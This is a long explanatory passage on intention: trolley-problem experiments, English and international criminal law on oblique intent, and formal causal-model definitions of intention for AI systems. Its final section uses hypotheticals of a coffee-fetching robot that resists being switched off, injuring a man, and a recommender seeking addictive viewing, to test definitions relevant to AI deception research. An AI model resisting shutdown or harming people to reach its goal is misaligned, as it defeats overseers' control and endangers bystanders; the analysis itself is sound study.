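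Simon Fitzpatrick separates the closeness version from the direct agency version by imagining a car on the loop with somebody trapped inside. In one case the car is heavy enough to stop the train by itself, and in the other the train will stop only because of the passenger's extra weight. On his reading, the closeness and causal sequence versions condemn the agent in both cases, while the direct agency version condemns him only in the second.

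### Evidence from Göttingen

Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich had already used a story like the first of these for a different purpose. In *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person*, they doubted that people use the principle of double effect at all. They proposed that we attend to whatever the agent acts on. When he diverts the threat, we compare the harm it would do on each path, and the path with fewer victims seems better. When he moves a victim, we think about what happens to that victim and overlook the people he saves. Waldmann and Dieterich call this *intervention myopia*.

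In the first experiment, students at the University of Göttingen read four dilemmas and rated from 1 to 6 whether the agent should act. In one, a bomb will kill nine people in a restaurant, and someone could either throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. The students generally favoured moving the threat and opposed moving the victim.

The second experiment, with 123 students, tested the principle of double effect directly. A train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and an employee can send it onto a side track towards a bus with two. The average rating was 4.85 in the ordinary version and 4.74 in a loop version, where only the second bus keeps the train from coming back round to the ten. The difference was not significant. When the employee had to push the second bus into the train's path, the rating fell to 3.73. Waldmann and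 Dieterich concluded that it matters whether the agent moves the threat or the victim, and that using people as a means made no difference here.

Simon Fitzpatrick replies that the two passengers in the loop case aren't a means. The bus stops the train, and presumably an empty bus would have stopped it just as well. So on the direct agency version the employee is no worse than Denise, which is what the students thought. On the other two versions, he argues, the students should have seen the harm as intended and should have objected.

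This is his main argument for the direct agency version, and I think it is weaker against the closeness version than he suggests. William FitzPatrick says that removing a cancerous womb doesn't constitute the child's death because the two events happen to different objects. The bus and its passengers are different objects too, but FitzPatrick also says that destroying an area does constitute destroying its occupants. FitzPatrick's rule therefore doesn't clearly predict what the students should have said, so their ratings can't count heavily against it.

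Other results are a problem for all three versions. Simon Fitzpatrick discusses a 2010 experiment by Waldmann and Alex Wiegmann in which a passenger on a runaway train is standing next to the brake lever. A collision with another train would knock him against the lever, killing him but stopping the train and saving five workers. The plan can't work without him, yet participants gave it high ratings. Joshua Greene found that most people also approve of diverting a trolley into a man so that the impact sets off an alarm and cuts the power to a second trolley.

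| Case | Closeness | Causal sequence | Direct agency | What participants said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | Side effect | Indirect | 89% permissible |
| Footbridge | Intended | Intended | Direct | 11% permissible |
| Man in front | Side effect | Intended | Indirect | 72% permissible |
| Bus on a loop | Intended, on Simon Fitzpatrick's reading | Intended | Indirect | Rated like the switch |
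| Man on a loop | Intended | Intended | Direct | Studies disagree |
| Man and brake lever | Intended | Intended | Direct | Rated highly |

### The disputed loop

The direct agency version predicts that people will object when the train has to hit a man, as it does in Ned's case. Hauser and colleagues found that people object more in Ned's case than in Oscar's. But in 2009 Greene and colleagues found no significant difference between similar versions of the two stories, and they attributed the earlier difference to the original wording. Ned's story first mentions a heavy object on the track and then adds that "the heavy object is a man", while Oscar's story never describes the man as an object. Waldmann and Dieterich make the same criticism, and suggest that the phrase makes the man's cruel death easier to imagine.

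Simon Fitzpatrick suggests that the phrase may just make the man's role in the plan more obvious. But people don't always object when the role is obvious. In 2012, Matthew Liao and colleagues told participants outright that the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five if it didn't hit the bystander. Most still tended to think that diverting the trolley was permissible, even when they read this story first. They were more likely to approve after reading the switch case than after the footbridge case, so the verdict also depends on what people have just been thinking about.

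Another difference is that Waldmann and Dieterich asked what the agent *should* do, while Hauser and colleagues asked what was *permissible*. The bus passengers also faced serious injury, not death, and the choice was between two people and ten. Any of these differences could hide a small effect of intention. A much larger study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), found that people in every country considered the sacrifice most acceptable in the switch case, less so in the loop case and least in the footbridge case. This makes it harder to dismiss the loop effect as an accident of one website, but it doesn't show which rule produces the effect.

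Simon Fitzpatrick calls his reasons for favouring direct agency preliminary, and concedes that the evidence doesn't decide between it and intervention myopia. Kamm's example also raises a problem for his version. In the example, townspeople are too busy grieving to rebuild a bombed facility. They are necessary to the raid's success, but the planners need not aim at anything happening to them. If people treat everybody whose involvement is necessary as part of the plan, we would expect them to judge this raid as harshly as terror bombing.

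### The chairman and the environment

So far the question has been whether judgments about intention affect moral verdicts. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published evidence of the reverse effect in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other people heard the same story, except that the programme helps the environment.

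Among the 78 participants, 82% of those who heard the first story said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who heard the second said he helped it intentionally. The chairman's goal, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories.

The chairman in Knobe's experiment is in much the same position as Anscombe's indifferent pumper, who in her view doesn't poison anybody intentionally. Most of Knobe's participants would presumably disagree with her about the pumper, though their answers fit her view when the side effect was good.

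Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, not whether he *intended* to harm it, and Bratman treats these as separate questions. In later surveys, people were much less willing to say that it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment. So the experiment doesn't show that people confuse side effects with aims. They might say that the tactical bomber killed people intentionally and still accept that he wasn't aiming to kill anyone.

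Philosophers disagree about why the two stories get different answers. Knobe thinks that moral judgment is part of how we ordinarily decide whether someone acted intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. Edouard Machery's explanation doesn't involve morality. He described a man who orders a large drink and doesn't mind having to pay an extra dollar for it. People tend to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but are less inclined to say that he intentionally got the free souvenir cup that came with the drink. On Machery's view, we treat the dollar, like the harm to the environment, as a cost that someone accepts in return for a benefit.

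If moral disapproval shapes which effects people call intended, it is harder to explain their verdicts by the principle of double effect. People who call a death a side effect only because they already think it permissible to cause it can't use that classification to show that causing it was permissible. The problem is worst for accounts that rely on our ordinary sense of what someone is doing, including Chappell's competent observer and Delaney's felt closeness. Bennett's and Kamm's tests are less vulnerable because they depend on what the agent would do if the facts were different.

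Simon Fitzpatrick points out that the influence could run both ways, and that the quick, unconscious judgments behind trolley verdicts may not match what people say when asked directly. Both points are fair, but they make his hypothesis harder to test, because an experimenter can't check an unconscious judgment about intention by asking for it.

### Working back from the choice

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, asked people directly what someone intended and built a mathematical model to predict their answers. The 100 participants read about Hank, who throws a switch that sends a trolley from the main track to a side track. The eleven versions put one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether it was permissible to throw the switch, whether Hank did it *in order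 to* kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track.

The model infers what Hank's values probably are from his choice, assuming that he picks the action that is best by those values. It starts from the assumption that few people want anyone dead and that slightly more than half value their relatives above strangers. For those who do, a brother is worth thirty strangers. An outcome counts as intended if removing it from Hank's decision would have changed what he chose, a test close to Bennett's and Kamm's. To predict whether people will find the action permissible, the model gives four-fifths of the weight to the probability that Hank intended harm and one-fifth to the net number of lives saved.

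The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.97. In every version, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save the people on one track than to kill those on the other. But they were more likely to say that he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track. If he diverted the trolley away from his brother and towards a stranger, they tended to infer that he put loved ones first.

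These answers suggest that people are sometimes reasoning well when they attribute bad intentions. If Hank turns a trolley away from one stranger and towards five, it is hard to see why he would do it unless he wanted the five dead. People can reach that conclusion without disapproval distorting their judgment. The same explanation doesn't work for the chairman, because he tells us his reasons, and they are the same whether he harms the environment or helps it.

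The close fit doesn't settle whether people condemn Hank because they think he meant to kill. They mostly suspected him more in the versions where he did less good, so their disapproval could have led to the suspicion. None of the eleven versions raises the closeness problem, because Hank never needs the trolley to hit anyone. Testing that would require a case like Bennett's bomber, who needs his victims to look dead but doesn't need them to die. An experimenter could then ask people whether he intended them to die or only to look dead.

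## How does criminal law treat a harm that is certain but not wanted?

Jurors in a murder trial also have to decide what the defendant intended. A man might bomb a plane for the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the crew will die. Finnis and colleagues condemn him without saying that he intends the deaths. English judges have instead widened the meaning of "intention" so that a jury can convict him of murder.

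### Direct and oblique intention

Lawyers say that the bomber *directly* intends to destroy the cargo and *obliquely* intends to kill the crew. Oblique intention covers a result that the agent did not want but saw as practically certain. *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005), a consultation paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses the bomber as the classic example.

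The terms "direct" and "oblique" intention come from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For Bentham, a person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it is a link in the chain of causes that leads him to act. He obliquely intends a consequence if he foresees it as likely but the prospect of producing it is not such a link. Bentham's direct intention is close to intention on the strict account. His oblique intention is broader than the modern notion, which requires practical certainty.

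Glanville Williams argued in 1958 that the law should treat someone who goes ahead knowing that a result will inevitably follow like someone who desires that result. The Law Commission quotes a passage in which he sees no legal difference between the two. He also thought that the principle of double effect would encourage hypocrisy if it let people avoid a hard choice by "keeping your mind off one of the consequences". Finnis replied that this misunderstands the principle, which concerns the means and ends a person chooses, not where she directs her attention.

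Williams may be right that the bomber deserves the same verdict as someone who wants the crew dead, but the two need not have the same intention. Finnis proposed a definition of murder that would cover both killing with intent to kill, in the narrow sense, and doing something that one is sure will kill, without lawful justification or excuse. The bomber would then be a murderer whether or not he intended the deaths.

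### How certain must the result be?

English judges took decades to agree on an answer, as Lord Steyn recounts in the House of Lords decision *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burnt down the house of her rival in love, killing the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each gave a different test.

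In *Moloney* (1985), a man shot his stepfather in a contest over who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge held that a defendant's foresight of a result is only evidence that he intended it, and that the probability he foresaw must be "little short of overwhelming". Lord Bridge also thought that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester clearly intends to go there, even if he only wants to escape his pursuers and would rather be anywhere else. On the strict account, the man could say that he intends only to get away.

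Lord Bridge also suggested asking jurors whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act, which left unclear how probable the death had to be. A year later, in *Hancock and Shankland*, the House of Lords rejected this guidance. Two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a colleague getting to work, and killed his taxi driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the man.

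The Court of Appeal gave a clearer direction in *Nedrick* (1986), after a man set fire to a house and killed a child. Woollin's case tested that direction. He lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he didn't want to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

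Under the *Nedrick* direction, as amended in *Woollin*, jurors are "not entitled to find the necessary intention" unless they are sure of two things:

1. Given what the defendant did, death or serious bodily harm was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)".
2. The defendant "appreciated that such was the case".

Judges use this direction only in the rare cases where it isn't enough to ask the jury whether the defendant intended to kill or cause serious harm. The direction excludes some very dangerous people. Lord Steyn conceded that it might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, because the terrorist may not have been virtually certain that anyone would die. He thought a manslaughter conviction, which can carry a life sentence, was an adequate alternative.

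### Does the test define intention?

The direction states only when jurors may not find intention, so virtual certainty might be necessary for oblique intention without being sufficient. Yet Lord Steyn wrote, as if defining intention, that under the direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

The Court of Appeal took the weaker reading in *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), in which the defendants threw a young man who couldn't swim from a bridge into a river. It held that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law. The trial judge was therefore wrong to tell the jury that they *must* find intention if the defendants had foreseen death as virtually certain, but the court upheld the convictions.

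Jurors may therefore find that a defendant intended a death he was sure would follow, but they don't have to. Tadros and the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, whose objections appear in the Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025), complain that nobody has said when a jury should decline to find intention. The strict account would give jurors a test, which is whether the defendant acted in order to kill, but if they used it they would never find oblique intention. They more likely consider how bad the defendant's conduct was. That would defeat the principle of double effect by making it circular, since the principle uses intention to judge conduct. For a court, the main problem is that two juries may treat the same conduct differently.

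Lord Goff gave an example that supports leaving jurors some freedom. A father is trapped by fire in an attic with his two small daughters. He throws one of them out of the window to the crowd below, because she will certainly burn if she stays, and the fall kills her. Even if he is virtually certain that the fall will kill her, it would be absurd to make a jury find that he intended her death, since he throws her out to save her life.

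In 2005 the Law Commission considered a full definition of intention that included virtual certainty, except where it was the defendant's "specific purpose to avoid" the result. The exception would protect the father but not the tactical bomber, who isn't dropping his bombs to save the civilians.

In 2006 the Law Commission recommended writing the existing test into statute, but the government didn't act on the proposal. In August 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on whether intention needs a statutory definition. Its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), published in June, proposes dividing murder into two offences. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill and carry a mandatory life sentence, while second-degree murder would require an intention to cause serious injury. The summary does not propose a definition of intention. The consultation closed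 on 30 September 2026, and the timetable in the Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) puts the final report in 2028, so the *Woollin* direction remains in force.

The proposed division would make redescription more important. At present, an intention to cause serious harm is enough for murder, much as Cavanaugh thinks an intention to do grave bodily harm is enough to condemn the craniotomy. If the explorers in Foot's cave admitted that they meant to blast a man's body apart, they would have the intention that murder requires, even if they denied intending his death. Under the proposal, that admission wouldn't be enough for first-degree murder, and prosecutors would have to use the virtual certainty test to show that the explorers intended to kill.

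### Surgeons, doctors and other defences

A hard case for the test came two years after *Woollin*, in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2000). Jodie and Mary, as the judges called them, were twins joined at the pelvis. Mary survived only because Jodie's body supplied her with blood. According to the University of Cambridge's *Criminal Law*, the medical evidence was that both twins would die before their first birthday if surgeons left them joined, and that if surgeons separated them, Jodie would probably live and Mary would certainly die. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent, so the three Court of Appeal judges had to decide whether the operation would be lawful.

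The hospital's barrister argued that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie and that Mary's death would be a side effect. The strict account supports this argument, because Mary's death would do nothing to help Jodie. But two of the judges, Ward and Brooke, held that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend to kill Mary, even if they did not want to. The third, Robert Walker, thought her death would not be the purpose or intention of the operation.

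All three judges allowed the surgery. Brooke relied on necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to avoid a greater evil. English courts had refused this defence for murder since 1884, when they convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. Brooke distinguished the twins' case partly because Mary was bound to die soon whatever the surgeons did, so nobody had to choose a victim. Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie against a threat to her life. Both judges had classed the surgeons as intentional killers, so they needed an exceptional defence to find that the operation would not be murder.

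The same difficulty arises more often when doctors relieve pain. In 1957 a jury acquitted Dr John Bodkin Adams of murdering a patient to whom he had given increasing doses of morphine. The judge, Devlin, told the jurors that a doctor may do what is proper and necessary to relieve suffering even if it incidentally shortens life. He denied that doctors have a special defence and explained that if treatment makes a patient die on Monday instead of Tuesday, then as a matter of common sense the illness killed her.

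Devlin's explanation is hard to accept. If a nephew gave the same patient the same dose to get his inheritance a day earlier, nobody would say that the illness was the only cause of her death. Kennedy and Grubb, whose textbook the Law Commission cites, think Devlin must have meant that the doctor doesn't intend the death. They conclude that the law can't justify the acquittal on that ground, because it counts a death the doctor knows will follow as one he intends. They think the law should instead openly treat some intentional acts as blameless because of their social worth.

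### Purpose and knowledge

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, distinguishes purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is his "conscious object", and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates knowledge with a campaigner who blows up a factory that uses child labour. She is practically certain that the night guard will die, though she would prefer not to hurt him.

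The Code's murder provision covers both purposeful and knowing killings, so the man who bombs the plane is guilty even though he only wants the money. German law, as the Law Commission describes it, makes a similar distinction. A man who burns down his farm for the insurance, sure that his paralysed grandmother will die upstairs, has the second of three degrees of intent. A man who shoots his wife for her life insurance has the first degree, because her death is his means of getting the money.

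A standard of virtual certainty is hard to apply to the man in the cargo scheme if his bomb fails half the time. He can't be virtually certain that the crew will die, but he knows that they will if his plan works. To cover him, the Law Commission proposed including results that the defendant knows would be virtually certain *if he achieved his purpose*. If the bomb doesn't go off and prosecutors charge him with attempted murder, the *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, read literally, has the same gap, because it requires either a purpose to kill or a belief that his act will kill.

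The Code also suggests an answer to Pruss's zoo case, in which you shoot the zookeeper because he is the first mammal you see. To act purposely, you must have the *result* as your conscious object, but you need only be aware of the *circumstances*. If the victim's being human is a circumstance, you killed a human being purposely, because you aimed at a death and knew the victim was human. This resembles Pruss's own suggestion that a murderer need only know that his victim is innocent. The Code's answer doesn't help with the explorers, because the death they say they don't intend is a result.

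### Redescription in court

The virtual certainty test covers the explorers, the doctor who performs a craniotomy, Bennett's bomber, and even Johnston's bombers, who need only an explosion on a screen. They all knew that someone would die. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the death was close to the means, or ask, as Duff does, whether the plan would have failed if everyone had survived.

The tactical bomber, too, knew that people would die. His case showed that causal certainty fails as a moral criterion, but it is less of a problem for the law, which doesn't have to decide everything by intention. Murder requires an *unlawful* killing, and the law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians, provided the expected harm isn't excessive in relation to the military advantage. The tactical bomber's defence is therefore that his raid was lawful.

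The difference between the two bombers also affects which raids are lawful. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that protects victims of international conflicts prohibits making civilians the object of an attack and using violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population. Bennett's bomber can't escape the second ban by saying that he needs people only to look dead, because the ban covers terror, which he does aim at. Lawmakers can sometimes prevent this kind of redescription by prohibiting a harm that the offender's plan requires.

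### When only purpose will do

Some offences require the defendant to act *with intent* to bring about a further result, and foreseeing that result as certain may not be enough. Lord Steyn noted in *Woollin* that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, "with intent" means purposely.

In a 1947 English case, a jury convicted Steane, a British film actor, of doing an act likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist the enemy. He had made wartime broadcasts for German radio, and said he did so to protect his wife and children from the Nazis. The appeal court quashed the conviction because the broadcasts were as consistent with an innocent intention as with a guilty one. Steane intended to make the broadcasts as a means of saving his family, but he could say that their usefulness to Germany was a side effect.

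This excuse doesn't cover the means themselves. In *Yip Chiu-Cheung*, an undercover officer planned to carry heroin out of Hong Kong to expose a drugs ring. The court held that he intended to export the drug, however good his motive was.

Genocide is the most serious offence of this kind. The 1948 Genocide Convention covers killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and certain other acts, when the perpetrator has the "intent to destroy" the group as such, in whole or in part. International courts have generally taken this to mean that the perpetrator must aim to destroy the group. That aim can itself be a means to something else. A leader who destroys a people to take their land intends to destroy them, but he can reply that he only needed them to leave.

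Lawyers for Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, made a similar argument after Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. They said that the killers wanted to remove men who might fight and didn't mean to destroy a people. In 2004 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this and held that the massacre was genocide. The judges had no closeness criterion and inferred the aim of destroying a people from the pattern of the killings, the expulsion of the women and children, and what the killers must have known about the community's chances of surviving without its men.

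Krstić knew that others intended genocide, and he let them use his men and equipment, but the judges weren't satisfied that he shared their aim. They therefore replaced his conviction for committing genocide with one for aiding and abetting it.

Some scholars would convict people of genocide for knowingly contributing to a campaign to destroy a group, whatever their own aims. Subordinates could then no longer excuse themselves, as Chappell's camp guard did, by saying that they only wanted to keep their jobs. A rule that counted every foreseen destruction as intended would go much further. Under that rule, a commander who attacked a legitimate target, certain that the fighting would wipe out a small community nearby, would have the intent that genocide requires, even if he had done all he could to get its people out.

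## Can a formal definition say which outcomes an AI system intends?

English judges usually leave jurors to decide what "intention" means. Programmers who want to stop a machine from intending harm, or to check whether it did, need a definition that a computer can apply. Shoham and Leyton-Brown, who wrote an influential textbook on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell", according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). Computer scientists have proposed many definitions but haven't agreed on one.

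### Why researchers want a definition

Someone who misleads you by accident hasn't deceived you, so definitions of deception normally mention intention, as do many accounts of manipulation and blame. Researchers who study these things in AI systems have often avoided the term. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions a team that defined lying for language models without referring to an intent to deceive, because nobody had clearly defined intention for such models. The paper offers a definition of intention meant to fill this gap, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) has since adopted it as one of the conditions for deception.

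The law provides another reason. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, considers programs that learn on their own to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. If the owner didn't intend the harm and a program can't commit a crime, there may be nobody to convict. Evidence of what the program intended might at least help a court decide what its owner knew.

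Courts have so far looked to the programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades with B2C2's program at about 250 times the going rate. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when setting the program's fallback price months earlier. This reasoning is harder to apply to a program that has learned its own behaviour.

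Ashton lists twelve requirements that a legally useful definition should meet. In paraphrase:

1. The agent is aware of the result, or could be.
2. It could have acted otherwise.
3. It acts, and does not merely hope.
4. The result is one that its action causes.
5. It foresees that the action can cause the result.
6. A directly intended result need not be likely.
7. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
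8. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect.
9. An agent intends a future result of a future action only if it is committed to that action.
10. The agent's own view determines what it could foresee and cause.
11. The agent has the intention when it acts, and nobody can add it afterwards.
12. Intention doesn't depend on success.

The word "necessary" in the seventh requirement is ambiguous. When a man bombs a plane to collect the insurance, the plane can't explode in mid-air without killing the crew, so in one sense their deaths are necessary for the payout. Ashton treats the deaths as a side effect, so he must mean that a necessary means helps to produce the end. But his list doesn't explain how to distinguish such a means from a side effect that merely accompanies it.

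Ashton's own definition of direct intention seems too broad. The agent must be free to act otherwise, and able to observe the result and foresee that its action can cause it. The agent must also aim at the result, but Ashton counts an agent as aiming at a result whenever some alternative was less likely to cause it. By this definition, a father who throws his daughter from a burning attic does not directly intend her death, since leaving her there would make her death no less likely. But read literally, the definition implies that the tactical bomber directly intends the civilian deaths, because staying at home was less likely to cause them. Direct intention would then cover almost any harm that an agent foresees and could have avoided.

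### Fixing an outcome and asking again

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gave a more discriminating definition using a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In an example from *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011), three variables record whether lightning strikes, whether an arsonist drops a match, and whether the forest burns. Under one possible equation, the forest burns if lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. To *fix* a variable is to set its value by hand, ignoring its own equation and keeping the others unchanged.

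The definition also needs the agent's probabilities and her utilities, which are numbers for how good she thinks each outcome is. Let *U* be her expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables in a set *O* if *O* is part of some set *O′* such that:

1. *U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b*, with *O′* fixed at the values that *a* would give it), for at least one alternative action *b*.
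2. No smaller set within *O′* satisfies condition 1.

If someone guaranteed the agent these effects whatever she did, some other action would be at least as good for her. The definition depends on what she would do if she were guaranteed an outcome, whereas Bennett and Kamm asked what she would do if the outcome were missing.

The definition uses a set of variables because people can act for several reasons. Suppose Louis wants both his cousin Rufus and Sibella dead, and he plants a bomb where they are having lunch. If one of them were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Only the two deaths together satisfy the first condition, so he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, Rufus's death would satisfy the first condition by itself, and the second condition would exclude Sibella's.

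The answer also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both effects. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. This seems reasonable, since he would also give different answers to "Why work?" and "Why this job?"

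An agent can intend to *affect* something without intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she doesn't intend his death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends to bring about only the best of the results she thinks possible.

### The loop case in numbers

In the loop case, Ned can turn a trolley onto a side track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. Suppose Ned loses 1 unit of utility for each death and 0.1 for throwing the switch. Ned's utility is then −1.1 if he throws the switch and one man dies, and −5 if he doesn't and five people die.

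Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops in time. The hit causes both the death and the stopping. To find out what Ned intends, we suppose that he leaves the switch alone, and we set one variable at a time to the value it would have had if he had thrown it.

| What we fix | What happens if Ned leaves the switch alone | Ned's utility | At least −1.1? |
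|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five people die | −5 | No |
| The trolley hits the man | He dies and the five live | −1 | Yes |
| The trolley stops in time | Nobody dies | 0 | Yes |
| The man dies | All six people die | −6 | No |

Ned therefore intends the trolley to hit the man and to stop in time, but he doesn't intend the man to die. Adding the death to either of the other variables doesn't make the death intended, because each of them is enough without it.

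Now suppose a single variable represents both the hit and the death, and determines whether the trolley stops. If we fix this variable and Ned leaves the switch alone, the man dies and the five live. Ned's utility is −1, which is better than −1.1, so he now intends the man's death.

Nothing has changed on the tracks, and Ned still cares about the same deaths to the same degree. Yet under the definition, the explorers' excuse for blowing up the man in the cave works if we use separate variables and fails if we use one. Foot's question about closeness has become a question about how many variables to use.

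Merging variables can also make Denise, who turns a trolley onto an ordinary side track where one man will die, count as intending his death. If the turn, the hit and the death are separate variables, she intends only the turn. Fixing the hit while she leaves the switch alone would kill all six people, because on an ordinary side track the hit does nothing to save the five. But if one variable covers both the turn and the death, we get the same −1 as in Ned's case, and she intends the death. Likewise, if a modeller used one variable for the destruction of a factory and the street beside it, the tactical bomber would count as intending to destroy both.

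We can't solve this by always preferring the more detailed model, because added detail doesn't always narrow the intentions. In another of their examples, a student studies to get good grades, which are worth 10 to her and will bring her a job worth another 10. Studying lowers her utility by 1, so her total is 19. If we fix the good grades and let her skip the studying, she still gets the job and her utility is 20, so she intends to get good grades. Fixing only the job gives her 10, and the job can't form a minimal set with the grades because the grades are enough alone. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, which seems wrong. Now suppose we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her, and assign the grades' value of 10 to it. Fixing the accomplishment or the job alone isn't enough, but fixing both is, so she now intends to get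 the job.

### What Ward and colleagues repair

Ward and colleagues start from the same idea but correct how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get from affecting a variable to intending a particular result.

Suppose a program recommends videos and earns a reward when people watch. It can match their tastes or show them something addictive. It earns its highest reward when people fall asleep with the app running, though it can't make them fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to bring about the best possible result. Their definition therefore wrongly counts watching as intended when people have fallen asleep, and as unintended when the program's addictive videos keep them watching.

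Ward and colleagues ask about each *setting*, meaning a way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. They also replace single actions with *policies*, which are rules for choosing what to do. An agent following policy *p* intends outcomes *O* in a setting *e* if there is a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of settings *W* that includes *e*, such that:

1. *U*(*p*) ≤ *U*(*q*, with *Y* fixed in the settings *W* as *p* would leave it), for at least one alternative policy *q*.
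2. Neither *Y* nor *W* can be smaller.

The full version of their definition lets each outcome have its own set of settings. Under this version, the program intends people to keep watching in the settings where its choice of videos affects whether they do. It doesn't intend sleeping users to "watch", because they would have done so whatever it recommended.

They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have occurred without the decision, perhaps with some other facts held fixed. An agent therefore can't intend something it believes it can't influence.

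Two further theorems concern diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it. First, if an agent intends an outcome, there must be a path of arrows from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. The payout lies on a path from his decision to his utility but the destruction of the car doesn't, so he doesn't intend it. Second, for any diagram with such a path through an outcome, we can choose equations and probabilities so that the agent intends that outcome.

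The diagram excludes the car only because Bob doesn't care about it. If he regretted losing it, the diagram would have an arrow from the car to his utility, and we would need the numbers to show that he didn't intend to destroy it. Ned also cares about the man on the loop, so the man's death lies on a path to Ned's utility in both models. The path test can therefore rule out intent for effects the agent is indifferent to, but not for harms it would prefer to avoid.

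The definition covers means as well as ends, which matters for AI safety because researchers worry about harmful means to harmless goals. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot fetches coffee. It intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if someone guaranteed that step's result.

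Suppose the robot resists by knocking over a man who is reaching for the switch, and injures him. If someone guaranteed that he would not reach the switch, the robot could leave him alone and still fetch the coffee. If someone guaranteed only that he would be injured, he might still switch the robot off. So under the repaired definition, the robot intends to stop him but not to injure him. But if the model uses a single variable for his being knocked down and hurt, the robot intends both. The definition's verdict therefore still depends on the choice of variables.

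The theorem about actual causes has the same limitation. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes two logically equivalent models of a faulty doorbell. One has an extra variable that only records whether two of the faults both occur. Under one version of the standard definition, adding this variable changes whether one of those two faults is an actual cause of the final failure.

### Using the agent's own model

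Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the choice should depend on the agent. They think a single variable is appropriate if Ned can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. Ward and colleagues also say that intention depends on the agent's own causal model, and their example resembles the case of Oedipus. A different Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His model has one variable for the uncle's death and another for the pedestrian's, so he can intend the first without intending the second.

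This works when the agent lacks information, as Louis and Oedipus do. But the cave explorers know that the blast will kill the man, and they can distinguish between his body being blown apart and his dying, so if we use their model, their excuse succeeds. A less imaginative explorer who lit the same fuse for the same reason would intend the death. Bennett's inconceivability test also relied on imagination, but it used an ordinary person's imagination and so gave the same answer for both explorers.

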